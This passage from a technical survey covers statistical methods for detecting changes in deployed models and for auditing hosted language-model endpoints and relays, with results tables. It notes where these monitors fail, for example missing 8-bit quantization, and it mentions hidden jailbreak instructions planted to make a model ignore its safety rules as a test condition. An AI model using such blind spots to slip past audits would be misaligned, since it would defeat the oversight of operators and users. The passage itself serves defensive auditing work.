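A test at the 5% level that runs every hour will raise about 0.05 × 8,760 = 438 false alarms a year on an unchanged model. The operator could keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5% with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. Each hourly test would then use the level 0.05/8,760, or about 0.000006. But a permutation test needs about 175,000 shuffles to produce a p-value that small, and each test would miss all but very large changes. A monitor can detect a small, persistent change much sooner by adding up the weak evidence from each hour.

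### Run length and detection delay

The average run length of a monitor is the expected number of steps until its first alarm if nothing changes. Its detection delay is the number of steps from a change to the alarm. If hourly tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the average run length is 1/0.05 = 20 hours. Raising the alarm threshold increases both the average run length and the detection delay.

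Suppose a monitor computes one score an hour. The scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and a change in the model raises their mean from 0 to 1. A Shewhart chart raises an alarm when a single score passes a threshold. CUSUM (cumulative sum) adds up evidence across hours. The CUSUM delays below come from a standard approximation.

| Average run length | Mean delay, Shewhart chart | Mean delay, CUSUM |
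|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 55 hours | 10 hours |
| 8,760 hours (one year) | 276 hours | 15 hours |

The Shewhart chart and CUSUM detect changes about equally fast when they are set to allow frequent false alarms. With only one false alarm allowed a year, the Shewhart chart takes more than eleven days to detect a change that CUSUM detects in 15 hours.

### How CUSUM works

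CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running sum of the logarithm of the density ratio r, with a floor at zero:

$$S_t=\max\big(0,\;S_{t-1}+\ln r(x_t)\big),\qquad S_0=0.$$

In the chatbot example, broken output rose from 0.1% to 5% of all output. Each answer then lowers the sum by 0.057, each refusal raises it by 0.01, and each broken output raises it by ln 50 = 3.91. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, prove a result that implies an average run length of at least 1,000 outputs for a threshold of ln 1,000, or 6.9. A run might go like this:

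1. While the chatbot gives ordinary answers, the sum stays at or near 0.
2. A broken output raises it to 3.91.
3. Ten answers lower it to 3.34.
4. A second broken output raises it to 7.25, and the monitor raises an alarm.

If about 70 normal answers had followed the first broken output, the sum would have returned to zero. The floor at zero matters because nobody knows when a change will begin. Without it, months of normal answers would push the sum far below zero, and a real change would first have to bring it back up. With the floor, S_t is the largest total of log ratios over all possible starting points, or zero if every total is negative.

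After the change, the sum rises by an average of 0.148 per output, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the current distribution to the reference distribution. An alarm therefore takes about 47 outputs (6.9/0.148). When both distributions are known, no monitor with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay, as Wei and Xie (2022) note in *Online Kernel CUSUM for Change-Point Detection*.

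But CUSUM needs a density ratio that describes the change that actually occurs. If refusals doubled to 20% and broken output stayed at 0.1%, the sum above would fall by 0.04 per output on average. The monitor would almost never raise an alarm, because its ratio describes a different change.

### Kernel CUSUM

An operator usually has plenty of reference data but doesn't know what the next change will look like. Flynn and Yoo (2019), in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm*, replaced the log ratio with a statistic based on the MMD between incoming items and reference samples. Their version takes little computation but has less power than the full MMD, so Wei and Xie built a detector around the full statistic. At each step, it does the following:

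1. It takes the latest B items, for every B from 2 up to a window length such as 50.
2. It computes the squared MMD between those items and each of several reference blocks of the same size, and averages the results.
3. It divides the average by the standard deviation that the average would have if nothing had changed.
4. It raises an alarm if the largest result over all B exceeds a threshold b.

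Trying every block size B serves the same purpose as CUSUM's floor, because one of the blocks will contain only the items since the change. An older detector, Scan B, uses a single block size, so its block mixes items from before and after a change for a while.

Wei and Xie show that the mean delay is about b/(ρ·MMD²), where the constant ρ depends on the noise in the MMD estimate. Halving the squared MMD therefore doubles the delay. The window needs to grow only with the logarithm of the average run length, so going from one false alarm per 1,000 steps to one per million roughly doubles the required window.

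They tested the detectors at a target average run length of 1,000 steps, on data whose distribution changed from a 20-dimensional Gaussian to a mixture of Gaussians at step 100. The mean detection delay was 29 steps for their detector, 35 for Scan B and 296 for Flynn and Yoo's. CUSUM, which was given both distributions, took 13 steps. In a similar test with 50 coordinates, CUSUM took 2 steps and the kernel version took 47, so not knowing the distributions lengthened the delay far more there.

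Results on real data were mixed. In accelerometer recordings of one person, the kernel CUSUM detected a switch from walking to jogging after 38 steps, compared with 74 for Scan B. But it missed eight of ten switches from walking to standing still, while Scan B detected all ten.

Wei and Xie also simulated changes from independent to serially correlated items, and they report the shortest delays for their detector. In three of the four settings, it raised an alarm in 57% to 59% of the runs that had no false alarm before the change, after about 350 steps. A detector that raised alarms at random, once every 1,000 steps on average, would raise one in 59% of such runs, after about 380 steps. These three results are therefore little evidence that the detector responds to a change in correlation.

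### Online density-ratio estimation

RuLSIF can also run on live data. De la Concha, Kalogeratos and Vayatis proposed a density-ratio detector for many related streams, which for a chatbot might be traffic from different countries, in *Online non-parametric change-point detection for heterogeneous data streams observed over graph nodes* (2021). They developed the idea further in *Online Centralized Non-parametric Change-point Detection via Graph-based Likelihood-ratio Estimation* (2023). The newer detector computes the two-way RuLSIF score for adjacent windows of each stream and adds up the scores. A penalty keeps the estimates for linked streams similar, so data from one stream informs the estimates for those linked to it. Each fit starts from the previous solution, which saves computation.

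In one simulation, 20 of 80 streams changed the shape of their distribution but kept the same means and covariances. With windows of 125 items and α = 0.1, the detector caught the change in all 50 runs. Without the links between streams, which amounts to running a version of RuLSIF on each stream, it caught the change in 58% of runs. With windows of 500, both versions caught it in every run. The delay was about one window each time, so a shorter window speeds up detection only if it holds enough data.

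These delays aren't comparable with Wei and Xie's, because De la Concha and colleagues located the score's highest point after each run instead of setting an alarm threshold. They had no sound and efficient way to set one, which they describe as an open problem for density-ratio detectors in general. Their simulations show that the score peaks at the right time, but don't measure how often it would raise a false alarm.

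De la Concha, Vayatis and Kalogeratos (2023), in *Online non-parametric likelihood-ratio estimation by Pearson-divergence functional minimization*, avoid refitting altogether. They update the estimated relative ratio f with each new pair of a current item x and a reference item x′:

$$f_t=(1-\eta\lambda)f_{t-1}+\eta\big(1-\alpha f_{t-1}(x)\big)K(x,\cdot)-\eta(1-\alpha)f_{t-1}(x')K(x',\cdot).$$

The update shrinks the old estimate slightly, adds a kernel centered on the current item and subtracts one centered on the reference item. The step size η and the penalty λ both decline over time. The estimate gains two kernels with every pair, so after a million pairs, each update takes about two million kernel evaluations per item. The method assumes that both distributions stay fixed. After months of stable data, η would be small, so the estimate would respond slowly to a change. The experiments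 used only synthetic data and measured how well the method estimates a density ratio, not how quickly it detects drift.

### Testing by betting

Another approach treats the monitor as a gambler who bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and can never go into debt. Before each observation, the gambler chooses a bet that meets the fair-bet condition, meaning its expected payoff is at most 1 per unit staked if nothing has changed. The gambler can't expect to make money on an unchanged model, so a large fortune is evidence of a change.

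By Ville's inequality, if every bet is fair, a gambler who starts with wealth 1 has a probability of at most a of ever reaching 1/a. If the gambler stops on reaching 20, for example, expected wealth is still at most 1, so the probability of reaching 20 can't exceed 1/20. An operator who raises an alarm only when wealth reaches 20 can therefore check after every observation, forever, and keep the total false alarm probability at or below 5%.

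Suppose an auditor sends a prompt to an endpoint and pairs the new answer with a stored reference answer to the same prompt, using each stored answer only once. If the model hasn't changed, each answer is equally likely to be longer, with a coin toss settling ties. The auditor stakes 60% of current wealth on the new answer being longer. A win multiplies wealth by 1.6 and a loss by 0.4, so the bet is fair: ½ × 1.6 + ½ × 0.4 = 1.

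| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answer longer? | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Wealth | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.7 | 10.7 | 17.2 | 27.5 |

Wealth passes 20 at the tenth pair, so the auditor rejects the hypothesis that nothing has changed. An ordinary one-sided test planned for eight pairs would have given a p-value of 0.035. The sequential test needs two more pairs because it lets the auditor check the result after each one.

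The best stake depends on how often the new answers are longer. If they are longer 80% of the time, a 60% stake reaches 20 after about 16 pairs. If they are longer only 60% of the time, the same stake tends to lose money, while a 20% stake reaches 20 after about 150 pairs. Practical methods therefore set the stake from earlier data. Later sections cover the behavioral-shift test, which bets on a language model's answers in this way, and Stability Monitor, which tracks hosted endpoints over time.

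Statisticians call the gambler's wealth an e-process if its expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time when nothing has changed. A gambler who knew both distributions could use the density ratio as the payoff, since its average under the reference distribution is 1. The logarithm of wealth would then be the sum in CUSUM, except that CUSUM raises wealth back to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Ville's inequality doesn't apply when wealth is topped up this way, so CUSUM has a different kind of guarantee.

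### Never a false alarm, or only rarely

Ville's inequality limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, which is a stronger guarantee than a minimum average run length, which only limits how soon false alarms come on average. Independent hourly tests at the 0.1% level have an average run length of 1,000 hours, but one of them is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (Song, 2026) also lists an intermediate criterion, a limit on the probability of a false alarm by a fixed date.

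A monitor with a long average run length can still raise many early false alarms. If its first false alarm comes in the first hour half the time and after 1,999 hours otherwise, its average run length is 1,000 hours. In Wei and Xie's 20-dimensional test, their detector raised a false alarm within the first 100 steps in 21% of runs, compared with about 10% for a steady rate of one per 1,000 steps.

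Shin and colleagues' e-detectors rule this out. A simple one starts a new bet of 1 at every step and adds up the wealth of all bets so far. If e_t is the payoff per unit at step t, the total is

$$M_t=e_t\,(M_{t-1}+1),\qquad M_0=0.$$

After t steps the gambler has put in t units, so the expected total is at most t if nothing has changed. If the monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches b, the average run length is at least b. Ramdas (2026) proves in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* that the probability of a false alarm within the first t steps is at most t/b.

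The observations needn't be independent, as long as each bet is fair given everything that came before. Shin and colleagues used an e-detector on the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball results from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that the expected point difference was at most −1 before the change and that no game's difference exceeded 80. They set the detector to average at least 1,000 games before a false alarm, and it raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

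Limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm makes late changes harder to detect. To cover a change at any hour, the gambler can divide the initial wealth among bets that start at different times, for example giving 1/(τ(τ+1)) to the bet that starts at hour τ. The bet that starts at hour 1,000 receives about a millionth of the total and must grow 20-million-fold to raise an alarm. In the answer-length example, with one pair an hour and new answers longer 80% of the time, that takes about 87 pairs, compared with about 16 for a bet with the full initial wealth. An e-detector with an average run length of a year takes at most about 47 pairs, whenever the change comes.

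Setting a target for the average run length, the mean time until a false alarm, suits a team that investigates each alarm and restarts the monitor. An auditor who plans to accuse a provider publicly has more reason to choose a stricter limit on false alarms and accept slower detection.

### Counting false alarms over 30 days

*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, July 2026) compared common detectors on census records with 14 features. On each of 30 simulated days, a detector compared a new batch with a fixed reference sample. Singh drew the batches at random from the reference data, so every alarm was false. In a separate experiment with batches of 200, Singh gradually raised people's recorded ages by up to 20 years over ten days. The figures below are averages over five random seeds.

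| Detector | False-alarm days, batch of 50 | Batch of 100 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 500 | Drift days detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI above 0.2 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 84% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 90% |
| Density difference | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0% |
| Classifier with ROC AUC of 0.6 or more | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 46% |

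The density-difference detector estimates p − p′ instead of the ratio. PSI with its usual threshold of 0.2 is useless on small batches. With ten bins and a batch of 50, sampling noise alone gives each feature an average PSI of about 9/50 = 0.18, and empty bins push it higher. With 14 features, at least one is almost certain to exceed the threshold even when nothing has drifted.

The other false alarm counts are suspiciously low. A single valid test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm on about 1.5 of 30 days, and 14 independent uncorrected tests would raise at least one on about 15. Singh reports that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed results are identical with and without it. The stated corrected level is also 0.007, whereas 0.05/14 is about 0.0036. The study therefore can't show how much the correction helps. MMD may have missed the age shift because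 the columns differ in scale. One column holds values in the hundreds of thousands, and Singh's list of preprocessing steps doesn't include rescaling.

### A monitor for calibration

In March 2026, Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, introduced PITMonitor, which bets on whether a model's predictions remain as well calibrated as before. It needs a model that predicts a distribution for each outcome, and it needs to see the outcomes:

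1. It computes the probability that the model gave to a value no higher than the actual outcome. This is the probability integral transform, or PIT.
2. It ranks the new PIT among all PITs so far and converts the rank to a number between 0 and 1. If nothing has changed, every value is equally likely.
3. It bets on where the next number will fall, using a histogram of past numbers with 100 bins.
4. It divides its initial wealth among all possible starting times, as above, and raises an alarm when total wealth reaches 20.

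Farran tested it on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after. The competing methods ran with default settings. ADWIN compares the older and newer parts of a window whose length adapts to the data, and KSWIN repeats a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on a sliding window.

| Monitor | Streams with a false alarm | Delay, abrupt change | Delay, gradual change | Delay, change that spreads in stages |
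|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |
| KSWIN | 97.1% | 16 | 172 | 656 |

PITMonitor detected the change in every stream where it raised no false alarm. ADWIN did the same with shorter delays and fewer false alarms, but it has no false-alarm guarantee that covers an unlimited stream. The benchmark supports PITMonitor's guarantee but gives little reason to expect it to detect changes faster than ADWIN. The guarantee also requires the probability integral transform (PIT) values before the change to be independent and come from a fixed distribution, and live traffic often doesn't meet this condition.

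### Daily cycles and correlated requests

A permutation test requires requests to be interchangeable, but those in live traffic aren't. The mix of requests follows daily and weekly cycles, and requests that arrive together often come from the same customer, conversation or automated job.

Song simulated series of 120 measurements with no change, in which neighboring values had a correlation of 0.5. A permutation test that shuffled individual measurements raised a false alarm in 48.8% of the series, although its nominal level was 5%. With this correlation, 120 measurements contain about as much information about the mean as 40 independent ones. Shuffling breaks up the correlation, so the shuffled series vary less than the real one and the threshold is too low.

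Shuffling whole blocks of consecutive measurements largely fixes this but reduces power. Song measured power on series whose mean rose by 0.85 halfway through.

| Items shuffled together | False alarms | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.8% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 10.4% | 70.4% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 56.2% |
| 15 | 5.5% | 40.6% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 22.0% |

For a chatbot, the natural block is a whole conversation or all of one customer's requests. If each conversation has 20 requests with a correlation of 0.3 between them, 1,000 requests provide about as much information as 1,000/(1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 149 independent ones.

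Blocks of this kind don't remove a daily cycle. An operator can instead compare Tuesday afternoon with earlier Tuesday afternoons, or shuffle whole weeks. But when shuffling weeks with only one current week, the smallest possible p-value is one divided by the total number of weeks, so a 5% test needs 19 reference weeks. Fixed probe prompts avoid the cycle in users' requests, though server load may still follow one. An auditor who can still reach an approved older version can send each probe to both versions at nearly the same time, so the cycle affects both answers alike.

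### Reusing one reference sample

Hourly tests against the same reference sample are correlated even when the traffic is independent. If the reference answers happen to be unusually short, every current sample will look long by comparison. For a test of means with n current items and m reference items, the correlation between successive test scores is n/(n + m), which is 0.5 when the samples are the same size.

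The expected number of false alarms is still 438 a year, averaged over all the reference samples the operator might have drawn. But the operator has only one, and the false alarm rate depends on how accurate its mean is. With equal sample sizes, false alarms occur in 0.6% of hours (about 50 a year) if the reference mean is exactly right, and in 22% of hours (about 1,900 a year) if it is off by two standard errors.

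A larger reference sample reduces the correlation, which falls to 0.09 with ten times as many reference items as current ones. Betting needs more care, because multiplying payoffs is valid only if each bet is fair given all earlier results, and those results reveal which way the reference sample is skewed. Using each reference item only once, as in the answer-length example, solves this but depletes the reference data. PITMonitor solves it by adding each new item to the pool against which it ranks later items.

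An operator can also set the threshold for the whole procedure by running the complete monitor on many simulated or recorded periods without a change. In Song's simulations, thresholds that gave a false alarm rate of 4% to 6% at one fixed date gave 30% to 51% when the test searched 73 possible dates. Setting the threshold from the maximum test statistic over all the dates brought the rate back to 4% to 6%.

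### Gradual drift and when to reset the reference

Suppose the chatbot's share of broken output starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a week. If a monitor uses a rolling reference, comparing each week's 1,000 outputs with the previous week's, the expected increase is one broken output, which is well within chance. If it uses a fixed reference sample from the start, the difference after ten weeks is about 11 broken outputs compared with 1. Song points out that a rolling reference can also miss a sudden change, because once both windows contain only data from after the change, their distributions are the same, and the detector may have kept no earlier evidence.

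PITMonitor has a milder form of this weakness, because new items gradually fill the pool it ranks against. Farran warns that the monitor may miss a change after a long stable period and suggests resetting the histogram from time to time.

A fixed reference has the opposite problem. As user habits change, the monitor eventually raises constant alarms for reasons the operator already knows. A sensible compromise is to keep both a fixed sample from the last approved state and a rolling sample from recent weeks. The rolling sample helps to date sudden changes.

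The operator should replace the fixed sample only after someone has found the cause of an alarm and accepted the new behavior. Replacing it automatically after each alarm would make a harmful change part of the baseline. The new sample should cover at least one full week, and the old one is worth keeping for later comparisons.

Each reset also adds another chance of a false alarm. If the operator starts a new test with a 5% false alarm rate every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year can reach 46%. Allowing 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the second and half the previous allowance for each later one keeps the total below 5%, but each new test then needs stronger evidence to raise an alarm.

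## Can samples of text reveal that a hosted model was changed?

Most endpoints return only text, so an outside user has to look for changes in samples of answers. An early attempt, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared how accurately the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 judged whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%.

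The first version of the paper had used only prime numbers, and accuracy on them fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. A critical essay, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tried 500 composite numbers. It found that the March version called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite, so neither could do the task. The revised paper added 500 composites of its own, and the March version did well on that mix. The essay had excluded composites with a factor below 30, which are easier to recognize and make up about 95% of composites in the range. Whether GPT-4 had become worse at this task therefore depended on which numbers the researchers chose.

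An accuracy score also discards most of the evidence in the text. To detect a fall in accuracy from 84% to 82% with 80% power, an analyst needs about 5,500 independent questions per version. If a change leaves accuracy the same, comparing scores won't reveal it, however many questions are used. On the prime questions, however, the average length of GPT-4's answers fell from 638 characters to 4, which a test on the text of a handful of answers would have detected.

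### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues compare the whole distribution of answers. A user picks a set of prompts and collects N prompt-answer pairs from a trusted reference model and N from the endpoint. If P and Q are the reference and endpoint models, the null hypothesis is that π(x)P(y | x) = π(x)Q(y | x) for every prompt x and answer y. The user controls the prompt distribution π, so it is the same on both sides, and a rejection means that the distributions of answers differ.

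The test statistic is the squared MMD, the distance based on average similarities, with the kernel

$$k\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\mathbf 1\{x=x'\}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf 1\{y_i=y'_i\}.$$

The first factor is 1 only when the two prompts are the same, so the test never compares answers to different prompts. The sum is the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where two answers have the same token. The program pads short answers to the full length L.

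This kernel can't separate all distributions, as the earlier example with "aa" and "bb" showed, but universal kernels can. The one-hot kernel, which is universal, equals 1 if two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. With enough data it detects any difference, but with 25 prompts and 50-token answers there are more than 10²⁵⁶ possible pairs of prompt and answer, so a small sample may contain no duplicates.

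A simplified example shows how much the choice of kernel matters. Suppose that at each of 50 positions, the reference model writes its favorite token 60% of the time and an altered model writes that token 50% of the time. Assume also that positions are independent and that the other tokens are too varied to match. Two reference answers are then identical less than once in 10²² pairs, so the one-hot kernel, which counts only identical answers, will almost never find a match. The Hamming kernel counts matching positions instead. On average, two reference answers match at 18 positions, two altered answers at 12.5, and one of each at 15, so the squared MMD is 18 + 12.5 − 2 × 15 = 0.5 per prompt. With ten answers per prompt in each sample, that is about as large as the sampling noise. Summed over 25 prompts, the signal grows 25-fold and the noise only fivefold, so the test will almost always detect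 the change.

### What the test detects

In their simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 short excerpts from Wikipedia in five languages, with up to 50 tokens per answer. They compared full-precision models with quantized ones and with watermarked ones, whose word choices carry a hidden statistical pattern that can later identify the text. With an average of 10 answers per prompt and a 5% false alarm rate, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4%, but its power varied widely between models.

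| Model | Watermark | 4-bit quantization | 8-bit quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% |

The test was also weak at telling 16-bit weights (fp16) from 32-bit ones (fp32). Its power there rose slowly with more data, while other tests in the comparison could reach full power with enough samples. The Hamming kernel apparently doesn't measure most of the difference between the two precisions.

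Whether a test detects a change can depend on the prompts. For the 8-bit Llama-3 8B, power was 100% on French or Spanish excerpts alone but 11% on English ones. An auditor who doesn't know which prompts are sensitive is better off using many, since power rose when Gao and colleagues added prompts while keeping ten answers for each.

Changes are harder to detect in longer answers. As length grew from 1 to 50 tokens with the sample size fixed, the Hamming test lost less power than the tests that count exact matches. But many endpoints return plain text without token boundaries, so the auditor has to compare characters, and one extra character shifts all the later ones out of alignment. Power against the 8-bit Llama-3 8B fell from 79% to 30% in a comparison of up to 1,000 characters. Collecting 50 answers per prompt instead of 10 raised it to 96%.

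Other changes were easier to detect. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples with a small learning rate. After 42 training steps, the test had more than 50% power, even when the training data were code and the test prompts were still Wikipedia excerpts. An auditor may therefore detect fine-tuning without knowing what the training data were about. The test had 100% power when a model was replaced with one from another family, and almost always had 100% power when the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, was changed.

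### The 2024 audit

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies that offered four of Meta's Llama models. Meta had published the weights, so the researchers could generate reference answers themselves.

They considered both 32-bit and 16-bit weights acceptable, which gives a composite null hypothesis: the endpoint matches one version or the other. They tested against each version at the 1% level and rejected the composite null only if both tests rejected. If the endpoint serves the 16-bit version, the test against that version wrongly rejects at most 1% of the time, so the combined rule does too. The rule lowers power, because a changed model has to look different from both versions to be detected.

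The audit flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints: all four from Amazon Bedrock, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. Each audit on one set of prompts cost less than $1. The flag on Amazon's Llama-3 70B endpoint is doubtful. The tests rejected that endpoint in 32% of repetitions on the Wikipedia prompts, the only prompts with reported results for that model. The final tally lists 58%, although it uses a stricter threshold that should have lowered the rate.

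The 20 endpoints that passed may still have served altered models. In the audit's setup, the procedure would have flagged an 8-bit Llama-3.1 8B 12% of the time and an 8-bit Llama-3 8B almost never. Together AI disclosed at the time that it used quantization, yet all its endpoints passed. (The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded the company.) *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that failing to find a difference is not evidence of equivalence and often reflects too small a sample. To support a claim of equivalence, an auditor has to state how large a difference would be acceptable and collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

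A flag doesn't show what changed, either. Perplexity's answers were less varied than those from Meta's weights, and the two sets were about as far apart as answers from Llama-3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. But a different sampling setting could make answers less varied without any change of model.

A flag also doesn't show that the answers got worse. On 20 coding problems, Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between pairs of endpoints or versions with the absolute difference in their accuracy. The relationship was moderate, with the MMD accounting for about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap (R² = 0.392). Fireworks' flagged Llama-3.1 8B endpoint solved 68% of the problems, while the two acceptable versions solved 67% (32-bit) and 39% (16-bit). Perplexity's endpoint solved 6%. A large MMD can't replace a quality check, but it is a good reason to run one or to read some of the answers.

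### Ranking one answer among many

Asking the same question ten times uses up requests and looks unlike normal traffic. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, ask the endpoint each question once and generate many answers to it from a trusted local copy of the model. The test works as follows:

1. It sends 100 ordinary user prompts to the endpoint, once each, and generates m = 100 answers to each prompt locally.
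2. It scores every answer by how unexpected its tokens are to the local model. A token's rank is 1 if the model considered it the likeliest next token, 2 if it was second, and so on. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks. An answer with ranks 1, 1 and 4 scores (0 + 0 + ln 4)/3 = 0.46.
3. For each prompt i, it computes the share of local scores s_ij that lie below the endpoint's score s_i, with a random number U_i between 0 and 1 to split ties:

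$$r_i=\frac1m\Big(\#\{j:s_{ij}<s_i\}+U_i\,\#\{j:s_{ij}=s_i\}\Big).$$

4. It tests whether the n = 100 values of r_i are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic sorts them and adds up their squared distances from evenly spaced points:

$$\omega^2=\frac1{12n}+\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\frac{2i-1}{2n}-r_{(i)}\Big)^2.$$

If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local answers. If quantization makes unlikely tokens more common, the values cluster near 1 and ω² grows. PITMonitor applies the same principle to predictions.

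Ranking within each prompt matters because some prompts draw much more predictable answers than others. Zhu and colleagues also ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the same scores without this ranking, and that test did much worse on quantized models.

In the experiments, a simulated provider sent only a share of requests to the altered model. Each figure below is a test's power averaged over all shares from 0 to 1, so a test that raised alarms at random 5% of the time would score 0.05.

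| Change | Rank test | MMD with Hamming kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Hidden jailbreak instructions, six cases | 0.86–0.89 | 0.75–0.82 |

Both tests reliably detected hidden instructions that told the model to ignore its safety rules, but they mostly missed 8-bit quantization. Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on 500 examples of either harmless instructions or harmful answers. The rank test detected the change within the first pass through the data and beat MMD in every setup. It also did best when the researchers replaced the model entirely. On coding and math prompts, it beat MMD in six of the eight quantization cases where either test had any real success.

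Each test used 100 requests to the endpoint, but the rank test also used 10,000 local answers and the local model's token probabilities. MMD had only 10 prompts, which is a disadvantage given Gao and colleagues' finding about adding prompts. So the table is good evidence that the rank test works well with few requests when the auditor has the weights, but it doesn't show which statistic is better in general.

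On live services, the rank test and MMD both usually found a difference between the local Llama-3.2 3B and the same model at two providers, Nebius and Novita. For Mistral 7B at Hugging Face, MMD found a difference every time, while the rank test found one 19% of the time. Zhu and colleagues traced this disagreement to a missing space at the start of each answer. When they restored the space, MMD's rate fell to 21%. MMD had correctly detected a difference in the text, but the model itself was probably unchanged. Removing formatting differences before a Hamming comparison is therefore worthwhile.

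The rank test needs the model's weights, so an outside auditor can't use it on a closed model such as Claude or GPT. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) describes LINEUP, a test that doesn't need the weights, for auditing relays, services that forward requests to other companies' models. The auditor has an ordinary conversation through the relay, then sends the same history to the official endpoint several times and ranks the relay's reply among the official ones. The history includes the relay's earlier replies, so both endpoints continue from the same text. If the relay serves the official model unchanged and the auditor collects 19 official replies, the relay's reply will be the least typical of the 20 only 5% of the time, whatever score the auditor uses to measure typicality. LINEUP is hard for a relay's operator to detect, but every audited reply requires several paid requests to the official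 endpoint.

### A cheap test for relays

Relays, which are unofficial resellers of model access, have an incentive to substitute cheaper models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes one that charged the official price for GPT-5 but returned answers matching those of GLM-4-9B, a low-cost open model.

In October 2026, Miao, Huang and colleagues introduced a test that needs only a few words per answer (*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*). The test uses five simple questions, such as picking a number, a letter or a color from a list. Language models are poor at choosing at random, and the choices they make most often differ from model to model. The auditor first asks the official endpoint each question 1,000 times and stores the counts. Each audit then takes 250 requests to the relay, 50 per question.

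For each question, the auditor compares the two sets of counts with Pearson's chi-squared test. Suppose the official endpoint answers "7" in 60% of cases and "3" in the rest, and the relay answers "7" in 40%. The pooled data give expected counts of 29.5 and 20.5 for the relay, while the observed counts are 20 and 30. The chi-squared statistic is 7.9, with a p-value of 0.005.

This statistic is a relative density-ratio score. With n current answers and n′ reference answers, it satisfies

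$$\chi^2=\frac{2n(n+n')}{n'}\,\mathrm{PE}_\alpha,\qquad \alpha=\frac{n}{n+n'},$$

where PE_α is the relative Pearson divergence from the current shares to the reference shares. In the example, α is 0.048, PE_α is 0.075 and the multiplier is 105. No kernels or fitting are necessary, because the ratio is just one share divided by another. The results below are therefore direct evidence that a density-ratio score can detect a substituted language model, but only from counts in a few categories. They don't test RuLSIF's fitted ratio on longer text.

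To combine the five p-values, Miao and colleagues use the Cauchy combination test:

$$T=\frac15\sum_{j=1}^5\tan\!\big[\pi(\tfrac12-p_j)\big],\qquad p=\tfrac12-\tfrac1\pi\arctan T.$$

The formula turns a small p_j into a very large number, so one revealing question can outweigh four uninformative ones. If one question gives 0.005 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.025. If two give 0.005, it is 0.0125. An auditor should leave out any question to which both endpoints always give the same answer, because its p-value is 1, which the formula turns into minus infinity, and that would cancel all the other evidence.

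Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in all 240 combinations of a claimed model and a different actual one, running each audit 1,000 times. Even in the hardest combination, the average p-value was about 0.005. They report accuracy for four claimed models, and more than 99.5% of decisions were correct for each. That figure includes only one honest endpoint for every 15 substitutions, so it is weak evidence about false alarms. For the same four models, an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and collecting the stored reference counts cost between $0.06 and $0.96.

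These were all swaps between distinct models, and MMD also easily detects swaps across model families. Miao and colleagues did not measure the test's power to detect quantized copies of the same model, so it may not detect smaller changes at the same low price.

The test can also reject an endpoint that serves the right model. When Miao and colleagues added instructions, for example to answer directly, in lowercase or in JSON format, DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% of its audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% under milder changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter output limit. A rejection is evidence that the model or its configuration is different, and an auditor needs further checks to find out which.

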